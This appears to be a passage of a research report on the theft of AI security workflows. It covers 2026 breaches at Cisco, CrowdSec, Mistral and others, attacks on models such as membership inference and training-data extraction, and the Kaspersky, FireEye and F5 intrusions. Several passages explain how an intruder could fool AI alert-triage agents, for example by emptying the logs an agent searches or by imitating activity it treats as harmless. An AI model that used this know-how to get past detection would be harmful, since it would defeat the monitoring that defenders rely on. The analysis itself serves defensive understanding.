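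Cisco, which sells networking and security products, was reportedly one of the victims. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) cites a report by the news site BleepingComputer that intruders used credentials stolen through Trivy to enter Cisco's software development systems and copied more than 300 private repositories. Some held code for AI products and unreleased products, and others belonged to Cisco's customers, including banks and US government agencies. According to SC Media, two of the AI products were AI Assistant and AI Defense. Cisco sells AI Defense to companies that want to protect their own AI systems.

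This account comes largely from an unnamed source, and by 8 April Cisco had not publicly addressed the extortion demand that followed. If the account is accurate, the intruders took code from at least one AI security product. That code might include the product's harness, instructions and rules, which developers normally keep in repositories. Large models are usually stored elsewhere because repositories handle very big files badly, and neither Hartman nor SC Media mentions weights. A small detector the size of the *EMBER* baseline, however, would fit easily among the code.

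The intruders also stole keys to Cisco's Amazon cloud accounts and used them in a few of those accounts. The theft of such keys could be more serious than the theft of the code, because companies often keep model weights and training data in cloud storage. It is not publicly known what the intruders did in the accounts.

Two security vendors have confirmed losing control of code, though their accounts are very different. One of them, Trellix, which sells products for detecting intrusions, acknowledged in May that someone had gained access to "a portion of our source code repository". It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the code or interfered with its releases. SecurityWeek's *Trellix Source Code Repository Breached* noted that the company had not said which products were affected, when the intrusion took place or who was behind it, and suggested from the timing that it might be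 connected with the Trivy attacks. heise's *Trellix breach* (2026) reported that a different group, RansomHouse, then claimed responsibility and offered a sample of the data. It is still unclear how much the group copied, so nobody outside Trellix can say whether the files included a detection model.

CrowdSec (2026) said the private repositories contained the code for its online console, some routines for running its service in the cloud, and some connectors and automations. Someone copying a security workflow from transcripts could not get the connectors or automations. CrowdSec also said that no customer data had leaked and that most of the code had changed considerably since May. It argued that code alone could not reproduce its service, which depends on the size of its network of users. This argument is plausible, although CrowdSec has every reason to play down the loss. A competitor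 that installed the connectors would still lack the attack reports that CrowdSec's users send in.

Attackers got into several other technology companies by similar means in 2026. At GitHub, an employee installed a malicious extension for a code editor (ThaiCERT, *GitHub Confirms Data Breach Caused by Malicious VS Code Extension*, 2026). Someone with stolen credentials took code from Meta, according to *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* (Kovacs, 2026). At the password manager 1Password, an intruder used an employee's GitHub account to take data and insert malicious code (Kovacs, *1Password Breach Exposes Customer Data, Internal Source Code*, 2026). The case most directly relevant to AI is the theft from the French developer Mistral. *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, says that a group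 called TeamPCP stole training data and code and threatened to publish them unless someone bought them.

| Company | Made public | Way in | What left | Confirmed by the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | April 2026 | Credentials stolen through Trivy | Over 300 repositories, some with code for AI products; cloud keys | No public statement on the extortion demand by 8 April |
| Trellix | May 2026 | Not disclosed | An unknown amount of source code | Access, yes; copying, no |
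| Mistral | May 2026 | A contaminated software development kit | 450 repositories of code and training data | Break-in, yes; it said core systems and user data were unaffected |
| GitHub | May 2026 | Malicious extension on an employee's computer | Data from about 3,800 internal repositories | Yes |
| CrowdSec | September 2026 | Token for a former employee's account | About 170 private repositories | Yes |
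| Meta | October 2026 | Stolen credentials | Source code; personal data of 1,500 people, mostly employees | Yes |
| 1Password | November 2026 | An employee's GitHub account | Source code; customer records, but no password vaults | Yes |

Many of these incidents share an attacker as well as a method. TeamPCP claimed the GitHub break-in, and Google's threat researchers blame it for the Trivy attack and for compromising LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to language models. Attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM. If the Discord group got its information from the Mercor break-in, one criminal campaign contributed to both the copying of Cisco's code and the unauthorised use of Mythos.

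Intruders have also entered an AI company without reaching its code. In October 2026, a startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had exploited flaws in business software used by Anthropic (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). According to Anthropic, what the agents reached included meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and internal chat messages (AiSeek, 2026, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours*). Anthropic said they did not reach source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and closed the access the same day. Employees discuss designs and problems in chat messages, so an intruder with enough of them might still learn some of what the comments in Claude Code revealed.

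### Why a stolen defence might never make the news

There appears to be no public case of anyone taking a complete, working defensive AI model from its owner's servers, let alone its harness and playbooks as well. Researchers have run Cylance's and Cortex's detection models outside the products, but they got them from copies the vendors supplied to customers. The Cisco case comes closest, but reports of it describe code rather than a model.

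That is less reassuring than it may seem, because the owner of a copied file still has the original and may not notice the theft. A thief's download of a repository can leave much the same log entry as a developer's. CrowdSec's repositories were copied in May, but the company didn't find out until someone told it on 16 September. The public learned about the outsiders using Mythos because they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

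Companies that notice a theft may not disclose it. In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board that April. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), it did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and appeared to have no ties to a government. By that reasoning, a company could also keep quiet about the theft of a detector, since a detector's weights contain no customer records in the ordinary sense. A security vendor has another reason to keep quiet, because other attackers would learn from an announcement that a copy of its product's defences was in circulation.

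Even public statements about breaches often don't say whether models, detection rules or playbooks were taken. They are mostly written to reassure customers, so they cover personal data, passwords and the safety of software updates. Trellix's statement emphasises that its updates are safe to install and doesn't mention detection models or rules. Playbooks are even less likely to be named. Most belong to the vendors' customers, and a hospital or bank that lost its playbooks in a larger break-in would probably report the loss of "internal documents".

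The thieves we know about are also unrepresentative. TeamPCP, RansomHouse and the group that tried to extort Cisco wanted money, and they announced their thefts to pressure victims or attract buyers. A state that had copied a detector to evade it would lose most of the benefit by saying so, and a competitor that announced a theft would risk a lawsuit. The thefts most useful to states and competitors are therefore the least likely to become public, although that doesn't show that any have happened.

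## What could a thief learn about defenders, customers and unfixed flaws?

A stolen security workflow can show a thief how to get a file past a detector. It may also reveal which attacks a team would miss, how its customers' networks are arranged, what data trained its models, and which software flaws remain unfixed. The best public evidence on the value of such knowledge comes from break-ins at Kaspersky, FireEye and F5, three companies that sell security products. The intruders took ordinary code, tools and notes, and none of the companies reported losing an AI model or agent. The cases are therefore analogies for AI theft, although AI workflows now contain the same kinds of information.

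### Which attacks a team would miss

A team's coverage is the range of attacks it would notice and act on. An intruder's action reaches an analyst only if a computer records it, a rule or model raises an alert, and nothing closes that alert automatically. A thief can use the team's files to find the gaps at each stage. The list of data sources shows what the computers record, the rules and thresholds show what raises an alert, and the agent's instructions and lessons show which alerts it closes.

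Suppose each of the three stages works 80% of the time. An analyst then sees 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of an intruder's actions. If each action is independent of the others, an intruder who needs five actions to reach a database has less than a 3% chance of completing them all unseen. Now suppose the stolen files show that the intruder can do three of the five unseen, using techniques the intruder already knows. The team could then see only the other two, and the chance of completing all five unseen rises to about 24%, more than eight times what it was.

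The rules for closing alerts may be the most useful part to a thief. Most of the harnesses that Tsegai and colleagues tested treated an empty search result as a sign of safety. An intruder who knew that a target's harness did this could start from a machine whose records the agent can't search, or delete the records first. The alert would still appear, but the agent would close it.

A state can also use coverage to find out whether anyone is watching its spies. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told the US Congress that the company records the digital fingerprints of every intrusion it investigates. It had 17 years of these records and often used them to work out who was behind a new attack. A spy agency that read them would learn which of its habits identify it. Mandia does not say that the intruders took these records. According to The Record,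 though, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suspected that the intruders in the wider Russian campaign of 2020 had entered American technology companies to learn how those companies track Russian operators.

### Customers in memory and case records

The triage agent at the accounts clerk's company keeps a record of the invoice email. The record names the clerk, the clerk's laptop, the accounts the agent checked and the manager who approved isolating the laptop. One such record is of little use to a thief, but a few hundred would show which administrators can reach which servers, which machines the company never takes offline, and how long it takes someone to respond on a Sunday.

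Past incidents also point to unfinished repairs, like the leftover access that let attackers alter Trivy. A case record that ends with "reset the remaining service accounts next month" would tell a thief where to look for something similar. (A service account is a login that software uses, so nobody notices when it behaves oddly at night.)

Security vendors hold such details for many customers at once. *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (F5, 2025) describes some of the files taken from F5 as mainly internal notes about dealings with customers, covering troubleshooting, feature requests and bug fixes. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, says some files also contained details of how customers had configured or installed F5's products. F5 said this affected a small percentage of customers. An AI support or triage agent that stores its conversations would build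 up similar notes automatically.

Some of this knowledge lasts much longer than the rest. Passwords change, people leave, and an address list may be wrong within months. But the layout of a large network changes slowly because rearranging it is expensive and risky, so an old record may still show where the important systems are.

### Was this file in the training set?

Someone who has a model but not its training data can still try to learn about the data. Membership inference tests whether a particular item was in the training set. Models usually fit the items they trained on slightly better than new ones, so an unusually confident answer is a clue. To judge what counts as unusual, the tester trains reference models, some with the item and some without it, and compares their scores with the target's. The result is a likelihood ratio:

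L = Pr[score | item in training set] / Pr[score | item not in training set]

The odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by L.

Suppose a criminal group has written new malware and wants to know whether an antivirus vendor already has a copy. The group puts the chance at 1 in 20, or odds of 1 to 19. The detector's score for the file is four times as likely if the file was in the training set as if it wasn't. That raises the odds to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%, so the vendor probably still doesn't have a copy.

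The test is harder to interpret for malware than this suggests. A detector may give a file a high-confidence score because it was trained on an older program by the same group, and the score alone can't show whether it was also trained on the file itself. If the group only wants to know whether the file will be caught, an ordinary scan would tell it that. The tester also needs similar data to train the reference models, and gets a weaker signal from a product that returns only a label.

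Large language models have proved difficult targets for membership inference. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that existing tests did barely better than guessing in most settings. The models had seen an enormous amount of text, most of it only about once, so each passage had little effect on them. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and colleagues, 2025) reported better results from tests that used many reference models, but the area under the curve stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings. The area under the curve is the chance that a test ranks a random training item above a random outside item, and guessing gives 0.5.

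A language model that a security company adapts to its own case records is more likely to memorise its training data than a huge general model is, because the company might train on a few thousand records and go through them several times. Results from huge general models are therefore poor evidence that a small specialised one won't leak its training records.

### Reconstructing the data

Model inversion attempts to recover what the training data looked like. The attacker starts with a blank or random input and changes it step by step, keeping the changes that raise the model's confidence in a chosen answer. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart did this with a facial recognition system and produced recognisable pictures of people whose names they knew.

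The inversion attack worked because each answer the system could give stood for one person. A malware detector's answer "malicious" stands for millions of unrelated files, so inversion would produce something like an average of their features. That average need not resemble any of the files, and more than one file can have the same list of features. A model trained to name the malware family, or to recognise the normal behaviour of one employee, would reveal more, because each of its answers covers fewer examples.

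Language models can leak exact text from their training data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) describes generating large amounts of text from OpenAI's GPT-2, picking out passages to which the model assigned unusually high probability, and confirming that hundreds came word for word from its training data. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports recovering over 10,000 training passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries.

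Attackers usually can't choose which passages they get this way. Repeated text is the most likely to come out, so a model trained on case records might reproduce an administrator account that appeared in hundreds of them but not one that appeared once. It might also invent a convincing server name. Carlini and colleagues could check their results against the training data or the public web, but a thief has no similar way to check details of a company's private network. A thief who could steal the agent's memory or case records would learn more by reading them than by questioning a model trained on them.

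### Flaws waiting for a fix

Security teams now use AI to look for flaws in software, and the private results can be worth more to an attacker than the model that produced them. The organisations with access to Mythos look for flaws through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and Anthropic also searches open-source software itself. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), an Infosecurity Magazine article, gives a count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. The last column below is an estimate of what the private details behind each group would be worth.

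| Status in the ledger, 2 November 2026 | Entries | Value of the private details to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 | High until users install a fix |
| Not yet reported | 193 | Highest, since the maintainers may not know of the flaw |
| Marked fixed | 217 | Useful against systems without the update |
| Duplicate | 1,654 | Little beyond the entry it repeats |
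| Withdrawn | 419 | Probably none |

The figure of 217 may be too low. On the same date, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 fixes among 5,087 reported flaws, including fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report. The ledger and the headline count evidently classify some flaws differently. Even by Anthropic's count, 4,458 reported flaws still had no known fix.

Other private records may be more valuable to a thief than the ledger's. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report all the confirmed flaws. Some of the remaining 4,147 may be duplicates or may have reached maintainers another way. A thief with the records could learn about the rest before the maintainers do. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also excludes flaws that partners such as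 Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

A reader of the public ledger can't see any of this. For a flaw that is still secret, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the flaw's details that nobody can practically reverse. After reporting the flaw, it adds the severity and discovery date, and it names the software only when the disclosure window closes. The details hidden until then can be precise. One entry, now published, describes a memory error at line 733 of a file in wolfSSL, a library that encrypts connections. An attacker with that information can start working out how to exploit the error without searching the whole library. Other published entries concern ClamAV and Suricata, which are security tools.

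Some stolen records would be of little use. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. A thief with a list of unreviewed findings would have to do the same sorting. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that attackers are known to have exploited only two of 442 publicly listed flaws credited to Anthropic. This is weaker evidence about secret flaws, because maintainers often publish an entry together with a fix, and an attacker would prefer a flaw that nobody is defending against.

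Stolen details of unfixed flaws also lose their value faster than they used to. For reports made from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the normal period of secrecy from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The company no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months, because other models are increasingly likely to find the flaws that its own model can find. A competitor or state with a strong model could therefore discover many of the same flaws without stealing anything. Stolen details would keep their value longest for systems such as critical infrastructure, where fixes take a long time to install and Anthropic will agree to longer deadlines.

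### Kaspersky, 2015

In early 2015, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab discovered intruders in its own network when a prototype of a new product for detecting advanced attacks flagged them during a test. Kaspersky Lab's *Duqu is back* (2015) says the intruders used malware that the company named Duqu 2.0 and exploited up to three flaws unknown to the software's makers.

The intruders looked at Kaspersky's secure operating system, its fraud prevention, its new detection products and the network that collects threat data from customers' computers. They were very interested in its current investigations of advanced attacks, and ignored the sales, marketing and legal departments. This is the closest of the three cases to a theft of coverage. Dark Reading's *Duqu 2.0 Attack On Kaspersky Lab Opens Chilling New Chapter* contrasts the Kaspersky attack with earlier break-ins at the security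 companies RSA and Bit9, where the intruders were trying to reach those companies' customers.

Kaspersky reported no interference with its systems and said the information was not critical to how its products worked. Kaspersky Lab's *The Mystery of Duqu 2.0* called the attack a huge bet that the intruders had lost. The company published the technical details of their malware and added detection for it, so the intruders probably had to replace an expensive set of tools.

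More serious harm came later. *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets* (2017), a New York Times story carried by the Anchorage Daily News, reported that Israeli officers inside Kaspersky's network had watched Russian government hackers use the antivirus software to search computers worldwide for the code names of American intelligence programmes. The timing fits the Duqu 2.0 intrusion, which Kaspersky had not attributed to any country. Israel told the United States, and SecurityWeek notes that the warning led to an order to remove the software from US government computers. Kaspersky denied any involvement in the Russian searches. If the report is right, the intruders' most damaging discovery was how someone else was using the product, which they could learn only by watching it happen.

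### FireEye, 2020

The security company FireEye investigated break-ins and tested customers' defences with simulated attacks. In December 2020, it announced that a state-sponsored group had stolen the tools it used for those tests (FireEye, 2020). The tools ranged from short scripts to complete attack frameworks. Many were already public, and none exploited a flaw that was unknown at the time.

The tools may not have been the main target. DW reported that the intruders mostly looked for information about FireEye's government customers. Mandia said they went after specific people and information, as if working from a list, and made no broad searches. He attributed this discipline and their new techniques to a foreign intelligence service. CyberScoop later reported that specific keyword searches helped lead the company to blame the Kremlin.

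FireEye limited the value of the stolen tools by publishing more than 500 countermeasures, which let other companies detect them. By February 2021, Mandia had seen no evidence that any attacker had used the stolen tools. The theft also backfired, because FireEye's investigation uncovered malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, whose software thousands of organisations used to manage their networks. This discovery helped expose a wider campaign that had reached nine US government agencies and roughly 100 companies.

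FireEye's response suggests that the owner of a stolen AI workflow could change its detection rules or help others recognise its attack tools, if it knows which ones the thief has. Neither step would undo what the thief had learned about customers. FireEye's intruders would have gained such knowledge if they read documents about government projects, although the company said at first that no customer data seemed to have been taken.

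### F5, 2025

F5 makes BIG-IP, equipment and software that directs and filters traffic at the edge of large networks. It discovered an intrusion on 9 August 2025 and, according to RH-ISAC, an information-sharing group for retailers, delayed the announcement at the US Justice Department's request. The intruders had taken some of BIG-IP's source code, information about flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed, and notes on customers' settings. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says investigators attributed the intrusion to a Chinese espionage group. F5 did not say what the intruders were looking for, but the stolen material would be useful to someone planning to break into those customers' networks.

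F5 released fixes for high-severity flaws described in the stolen information when it announced the theft in October. Customers downloaded the new versions 24,000 times in the first week. F5 said that it had seen no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws, and that it knew of no undisclosed flaw that was critical or let an attacker run code remotely.

One of the flaws fixed that month, CVE-2025-53521, was much more serious than F5 first thought. The company had classed it as a flaw that could make the equipment stop working. In March, *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, warned that attackers could use it to run their own code and were reportedly doing so. The severity score rose from 7.5 to 9.8 out of 10 after new information emerged about an attack, according to *Active Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in F5 BIG-IP Access Policy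 Manager* from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore.

Beazley Security's *Critical Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation in F5 BIG-IP APM (CVE-2025-53521)* says the attackers "appear" to have used the stolen data. That is possible, but the fix had been public for five months, and attackers often find a flaw by comparing software before and after an update, so they could have found this one without the stolen data. The episode shows that a vendor's private notes can understate a flaw, and a thief who studies the code closely may come to understand it better than its owner does. An AI system's severity ratings could also understate flaws.

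### American hacking tools in Chinese hands

FireEye's tools had little value to an attacker partly because they exploited no unknown flaws. Tools that did exploit such flaws have been much more useful to those who captured them. Symantec reported in May 2019 that a Chinese espionage group it calls Buckeye had used versions of tools from the Equation Group, which is widely believed to be part of the US National Security Agency. Buckeye was using them by March 2016, more than a year before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the originals. Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely rebuilt them from traces of an Equation Group attack, such as recorded network traffic.

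In February 2021, Check Point described a second case. Another Chinese group, APT31, had an attack program called Jian that closely copied an Equation Group program. Jian exploited a Windows flaw that let an intruder take full control of a computer. The copy dated from 2014, and Microsoft did not fix the flaw until March 2017. Check Point concluded that APT31 had obtained the original program's files, perhaps when the Americans used it against a Chinese target.

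Neither case involved AI, and in both the tools may have been obtained without a break-in at their owner. An attack program has to run on, or at least communicate with, someone else's computer, where it may be recorded. The comparison therefore fits AI agents that test or attack other networks better than agents that sort alerts on their owner's network. Even for agents that test or attack, it may apply to only part of the system. If the language model and harness stay on the owner's servers, the target can record the commands and any attack code it receives, but not the instructions that produced them.

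### What a thief would still need live access to learn

Stolen files describe a workflow as it was when someone copied them. They may show that a company had an unpatched server in June, but not whether an administrator patched it in July. A thief could have learned from F5's customer notes who ran BIG-IP, but would still have had to check each customer's equipment to see whether it was among the 24,000 downloads. The owner may also have noticed the theft and changed the rules, or left the old rules in place to catch anyone who relies on them.

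Files are also a poor guide to what people do. A playbook may require a manager to approve isolating a server within ten minutes, but the manager may be asleep, or the analysts may have stopped following that step a year ago. Case records help because they show past behaviour, but they can't show who is on duty tonight or how many other alerts are waiting.

FireEye caught its intruders through a type of alert that is often harmless. Someone had registered a second phone to receive login codes for an employee's account, which is common when a popular new phone comes out. An analyst followed up anyway and found that the employee had not registered the phone. A thief with FireEye's rules and old cases might reasonably have predicted that analysts would ignore the alert.

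## When is stealing worth more than building, buying or downloading?

A stolen security workflow can reveal a great deal, but competitors and states can often get much of what it contains more cheaply. A rival vendor can build its own product, resell another company's or adapt an open-weight model. A state can buy the same product as its target and test attacks against it in private. Theft makes sense only if its advantage over these alternatives justifies its cost and the risk of getting caught.

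### Estimating the gain

A thief's expected gain is roughly

gain = (value × share copied × share of useful life left) − cost of the theft − (chance of identification × penalty)

Value is what a complete, current copy would be worth to a particular thief. The share copied is below 100% if, for example, the thief gets the harness but not its connections to customers' tools. Useful life runs out as the owner changes the workflow, or when something equally good becomes free. The penalty is everything the thief loses if identified. A company might lose a lawsuit and its customers, while a spy agency might lose its access to the target and any secret tools the investigation exposes.

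The same formula applies to lawful routes, with the penalty set to zero. The next two examples use invented numbers to illustrate how the terms affect each other, not to estimate what a real theft would earn.

### A rival that wants a comparable product

Suppose a small security vendor wants to sell an alert-triage agent as good as the market leader's. A complete, up-to-date copy of that agent would bring in $20 million over its life, before costs. If someone proved the theft, the vendor would lose $30 million in damages and cancelled contracts.

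| Route (invented figures, $ millions) | Share of value | Useful life left | Value obtained | Cost | Expected penalty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the whole workflow | 80% | 90% | 14.4 | 1.0 | 25% × 30 = 7.5 | 5.9 |
| Build from scratch | 90% | 70% | 12.6 | 8.0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Resell another vendor's agent | 100% | 100% | 20.0 | 14.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Adapt an open-weight model | 65% | 90% | 11.7 | 3.0 | 0 | 8.7 |

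Adapting an open-weight model is worth the most of the four options, although it produces the weakest product. Theft would be worth more only if the chance of identification fell below about 16%. Without good open-weight models, reselling would be the best lawful option, and theft would be worth more than that if the chance of identification were below about 25%. Open-weight models therefore give the market leader some protection from theft, even though they also help its competitors.

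The vendor could start from the open-weight model and steal only what would improve the product most. Suppose each theft below costs $300,000 and carries the same $30 million penalty.

| Stolen part (invented figures) | Share of value rises from 65% to | Extra value | Theft pays if the chance of identification is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data and test sets | 80% | $2.7 million | 8% |
| Workflow design | 75% | $1.8 million | 5% |
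| Language-model weights | 67% | $0.36 million | 0.2% |

Stolen weights add little for a competing vendor whose own model can already do most of the tasks. Labelled data is harder to replace, because reliable labels take months to produce and outsiders lack a large vendor's supply of fresh malware. A stolen test set would show the competitor which changes improve its agent. The leading vendor's workflow design would let it skip many of the experiments needed to find those changes, because the leader has already run them.

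These thresholds depend heavily on the penalty. If the courts in a vendor's country ignored the theft, the vendor might expect to lose only $3 million, and stealing the labelled data would then pay at any chance below 80%. Such a vendor could also use distillation.

### A state that wants to stay hidden

Suppose a spy agency has broken into one ministry's network and wants to stay there for a year. Complete and current knowledge of the ministry's defences would be worth $50 million to the agency. If the ministry identified the agency, the lost access, exposed malware and diplomatic response would cost it $25 million.

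| Route (invented figures, $ millions) | Share of value | Useful life left | Value obtained | Cost | Expected penalty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the workflow's files once | 60% | 40% | 12.0 | 3.0 | 20% × 25 = 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Watch the security team's system | 70% | 90% | 31.5 | 5.0 | 40% × 25 = 10.0 | 16.5 |
| Buy the same product and test it | 20% | 80% | 8.0 | 0.5 | 2% × 25 = 0.5 | 7.0 |
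| Download an open-weight model | 5% | 100% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 |

Watching a defender's system in use takes the most resources and carries the greatest risk of discovery, but it also gains the most. Unlike an agency that has only copied files, one that can read the ministry's alerts learns about a new rule when it takes effect and can see whether analysts have noticed its own activity.

This result depends on how quickly the files go out of date. If they stayed useful for 90% of the year, copying them would gain $19 million, more than watching would. Detection rules may well last that long, but an agent's lessons, the list of exempt senders and the staff rota probably won't. An agency could also copy the files first and then watch for changes.

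Buying the product is better than copying the ministry's files because it costs little and carries almost no risk. The researchers who read Cortex XDR's rules needed only a copy of the product. However, a purchased copy doesn't reveal the ministry's own exceptions and thresholds, so the agency would still have to guess them.

An open-weight model comes last because it contains nothing about this ministry. The model would rank higher for an agency that wanted to enter hundreds of networks, because the agency could use it to look for flaws in all of them. Such an agency would also have more reason to steal from a security vendor, since one theft could yield notes on many customers, as at F5. A rival vendor might use those notes to find sales leads, but they wouldn't improve its product.

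### Free models on security work

The open-weight route was the best choice in the rival's example because it supplied 65% of the value at a low cost. Recent tests suggest that open-weight models could do at least that well on some defensive tasks. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 open-weight models with seven closed models, whose developers sell access but keep the weights. Each model read reports on an intrusion, worked out which logs would have recorded it, searched those logs and wrote a rule to detect it.

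The test normally allows 70 messages per task, and a model that runs out gets no credit even for the steps it completed. At that limit, the best open-weight and closed models scored too close together to rank. When Garg and colleagues raised the limit to 300, two open-weight models scored highest, but by so little that the researchers claim only parity. GLM-5.3-flash, from the Chinese company Z.AI, completed all 50 tasks for $2, compared with $50 for Claude Opus 5.

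The test left out Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6, which were stronger than the closed models it included. The rules were also far from perfect. The F1 score for finding the right log entries was 0.62 for GLM-5.3-flash and 0.68 for xAI's Grok-4.6, the best closed model on that step. A vendor with better private data could still sell a noticeably better product.

The evidence on sorting alerts is mixed. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reported that advanced models consistently outperformed less capable ones on 135 alerts, with GPT-5 almost perfect at recognising false alarms. But the test was small, and the models are now old. A good harness can also make up much of the difference, as it did in the later experiment by Tsegai and colleagues.

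Open-weight models were further behind on attack skills in July 2026. CAISI (2026), a US government testing centre, and its British counterpart tested whether Moonshot's Kimi K3 could turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks and break into a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed the network attack in only one of ten attempts.

| Task | Open-weight model | Closed models | Tested by |
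|---|---|---|---|
| Writing detection rules, scored from 0 to 1 | GLM-5.3-flash: 0.74 | Grok-4.6: 0.71; Claude Opus 5: 0.69 | Garg and colleagues |
| Running an attacker's own code through a browser flaw | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 flaws | 20 of 41 on average for the strongest models | CAISI |
| Attacking a simulated network with 32 steps | Kimi K3: 17 steps on average | 28.5 steps on average for the strongest models | CAISI |

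By autumn, the gap in finding flaws had narrowed. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI systems that find and fix software flaws. In October, DeepSeek V4 Pro was run in a published harness on a real company's code, and 94.5% of the flaws it reported were genuine. Lbath and colleagues count that as expert level, but the figure doesn't measure how many flaws the model missed.

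A free model still costs money to use. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that when models are used to find software flaws, open weights replace access fees with the costs of computing, engineering and checking the results. A cheap model that produces many false reports may cost more overall than an expensive one. But a thief would face most of the same costs, since stolen weights also need computers and engineers.

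Defenders sometimes prefer an open-weight model for reasons other than price. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the AI company Hugging Face found that commercial models refused to analyse material from a live attack, so it ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers. A rival selling to incident responders might therefore choose an open-weight model even if it could get a closed one.

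### How long a stolen lead lasts

Stolen weights stay valuable roughly until free models catch up. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If a free model catches up after five months, and a thief needs two months to steal the closed model and get it running, the thief has three months left before the free model is as good.

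Lbath and colleagues found a longer delay for work on real software. Open-weight models reached expert level at finding flaws almost 14 months after the first system of any kind, although this estimate depends heavily on a few early sources. AISI also measured delay differently, comparing the release dates of models with similar test scores, while Lbath and colleagues looked for the first published proof that a system could do the work.

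Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and GLM-5.3, released in August, nearly matched it on a test of browser flaws. But Lbath and colleagues found that only systems restricted to selected partners had reached expert level on code that specialists had already searched for years. Operating systems and browsers contain a lot of this code. A state could therefore still gain from stealing a restricted model, particularly if it acted soon after the model appeared.

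A stolen list of unfixed flaws may stay useful longer than a stolen model. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. The estimate predates today's models, and the rate is probably higher now. A stolen detector would stop being useful sooner to a rival than to an attacker trying to get an established malware family past it, because the rival needs a product that also catches new malware.

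### Designs that anyone can read

A vendor can get a lot of workflow design from published research. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) prints the full instructions for an alert-triage agent. The agent receives the alert, background on the person or machine involved and the last 25 related events. It closes the alert if it reaches a "benign" verdict with confidence of at least 0.7, or 0.9 when it runs inside the researchers' harness.

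The instructions also include a warning that legitimate activity often looks suspicious, with nightly backups, travel and engineers' emergency access as examples. A competitor can download this text for free and use it as a starting point. A spy agency would learn little from the published version, but it may have a reason to steal the version used by a target's own agent. From that, it could learn which legitimate activity to imitate and how confident the agent must be before it closes an alert.

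Leaks spread designs as well, as happened with Claude Code. Published and leaked designs reduce the extra value of a theft, although a vendor's customers, case records and connections remain private. In the rival's example, if public designs raised the open-weight product from 65% to 72% of the full value, stealing the leader's design would add $540,000 instead of $1.8 million.

### Antivirus code for sale

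In 2019, a hacking group called Fxmsp offered to sell source code and internal documents that it said came from three leading antivirus companies. Gizmodo's *Antivirus Makers Confirm—and Deny—Getting Breached by Hackers* puts the asking price at over $300,000 for about 30 terabytes of data. Thalen's *Hackers claim to be selling data from 3 major antivirus companies* puts it at up to $300,000, depending on the company. AdvIntel, the research firm that reported the offer, said the group's screenshots appeared to show an AI model, development documents and antivirus code.

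The companies' replies left most of the claim unproven.

| Company | Its response | AdvIntel's view |
|---|---|---|
| Symantec | No sign that the incident had affected it | Agreed that Fxmsp had not provided enough evidence |
| Trend Micro | Someone entered one testing lab and obtained low-risk debugging information, but no source code | Disputed this, and said it could show over 100 megabytes of stolen files |
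| McAfee | Aware of the claim and investigating | No public assessment |

Trend Micro's admission makes it likely that Fxmsp had taken something, but the files AdvIntel offered as evidence were also debugging files, so they don't settle whether the group had the source code. Nobody has shown publicly that the AI model was genuine or complete, or that anyone bought it.

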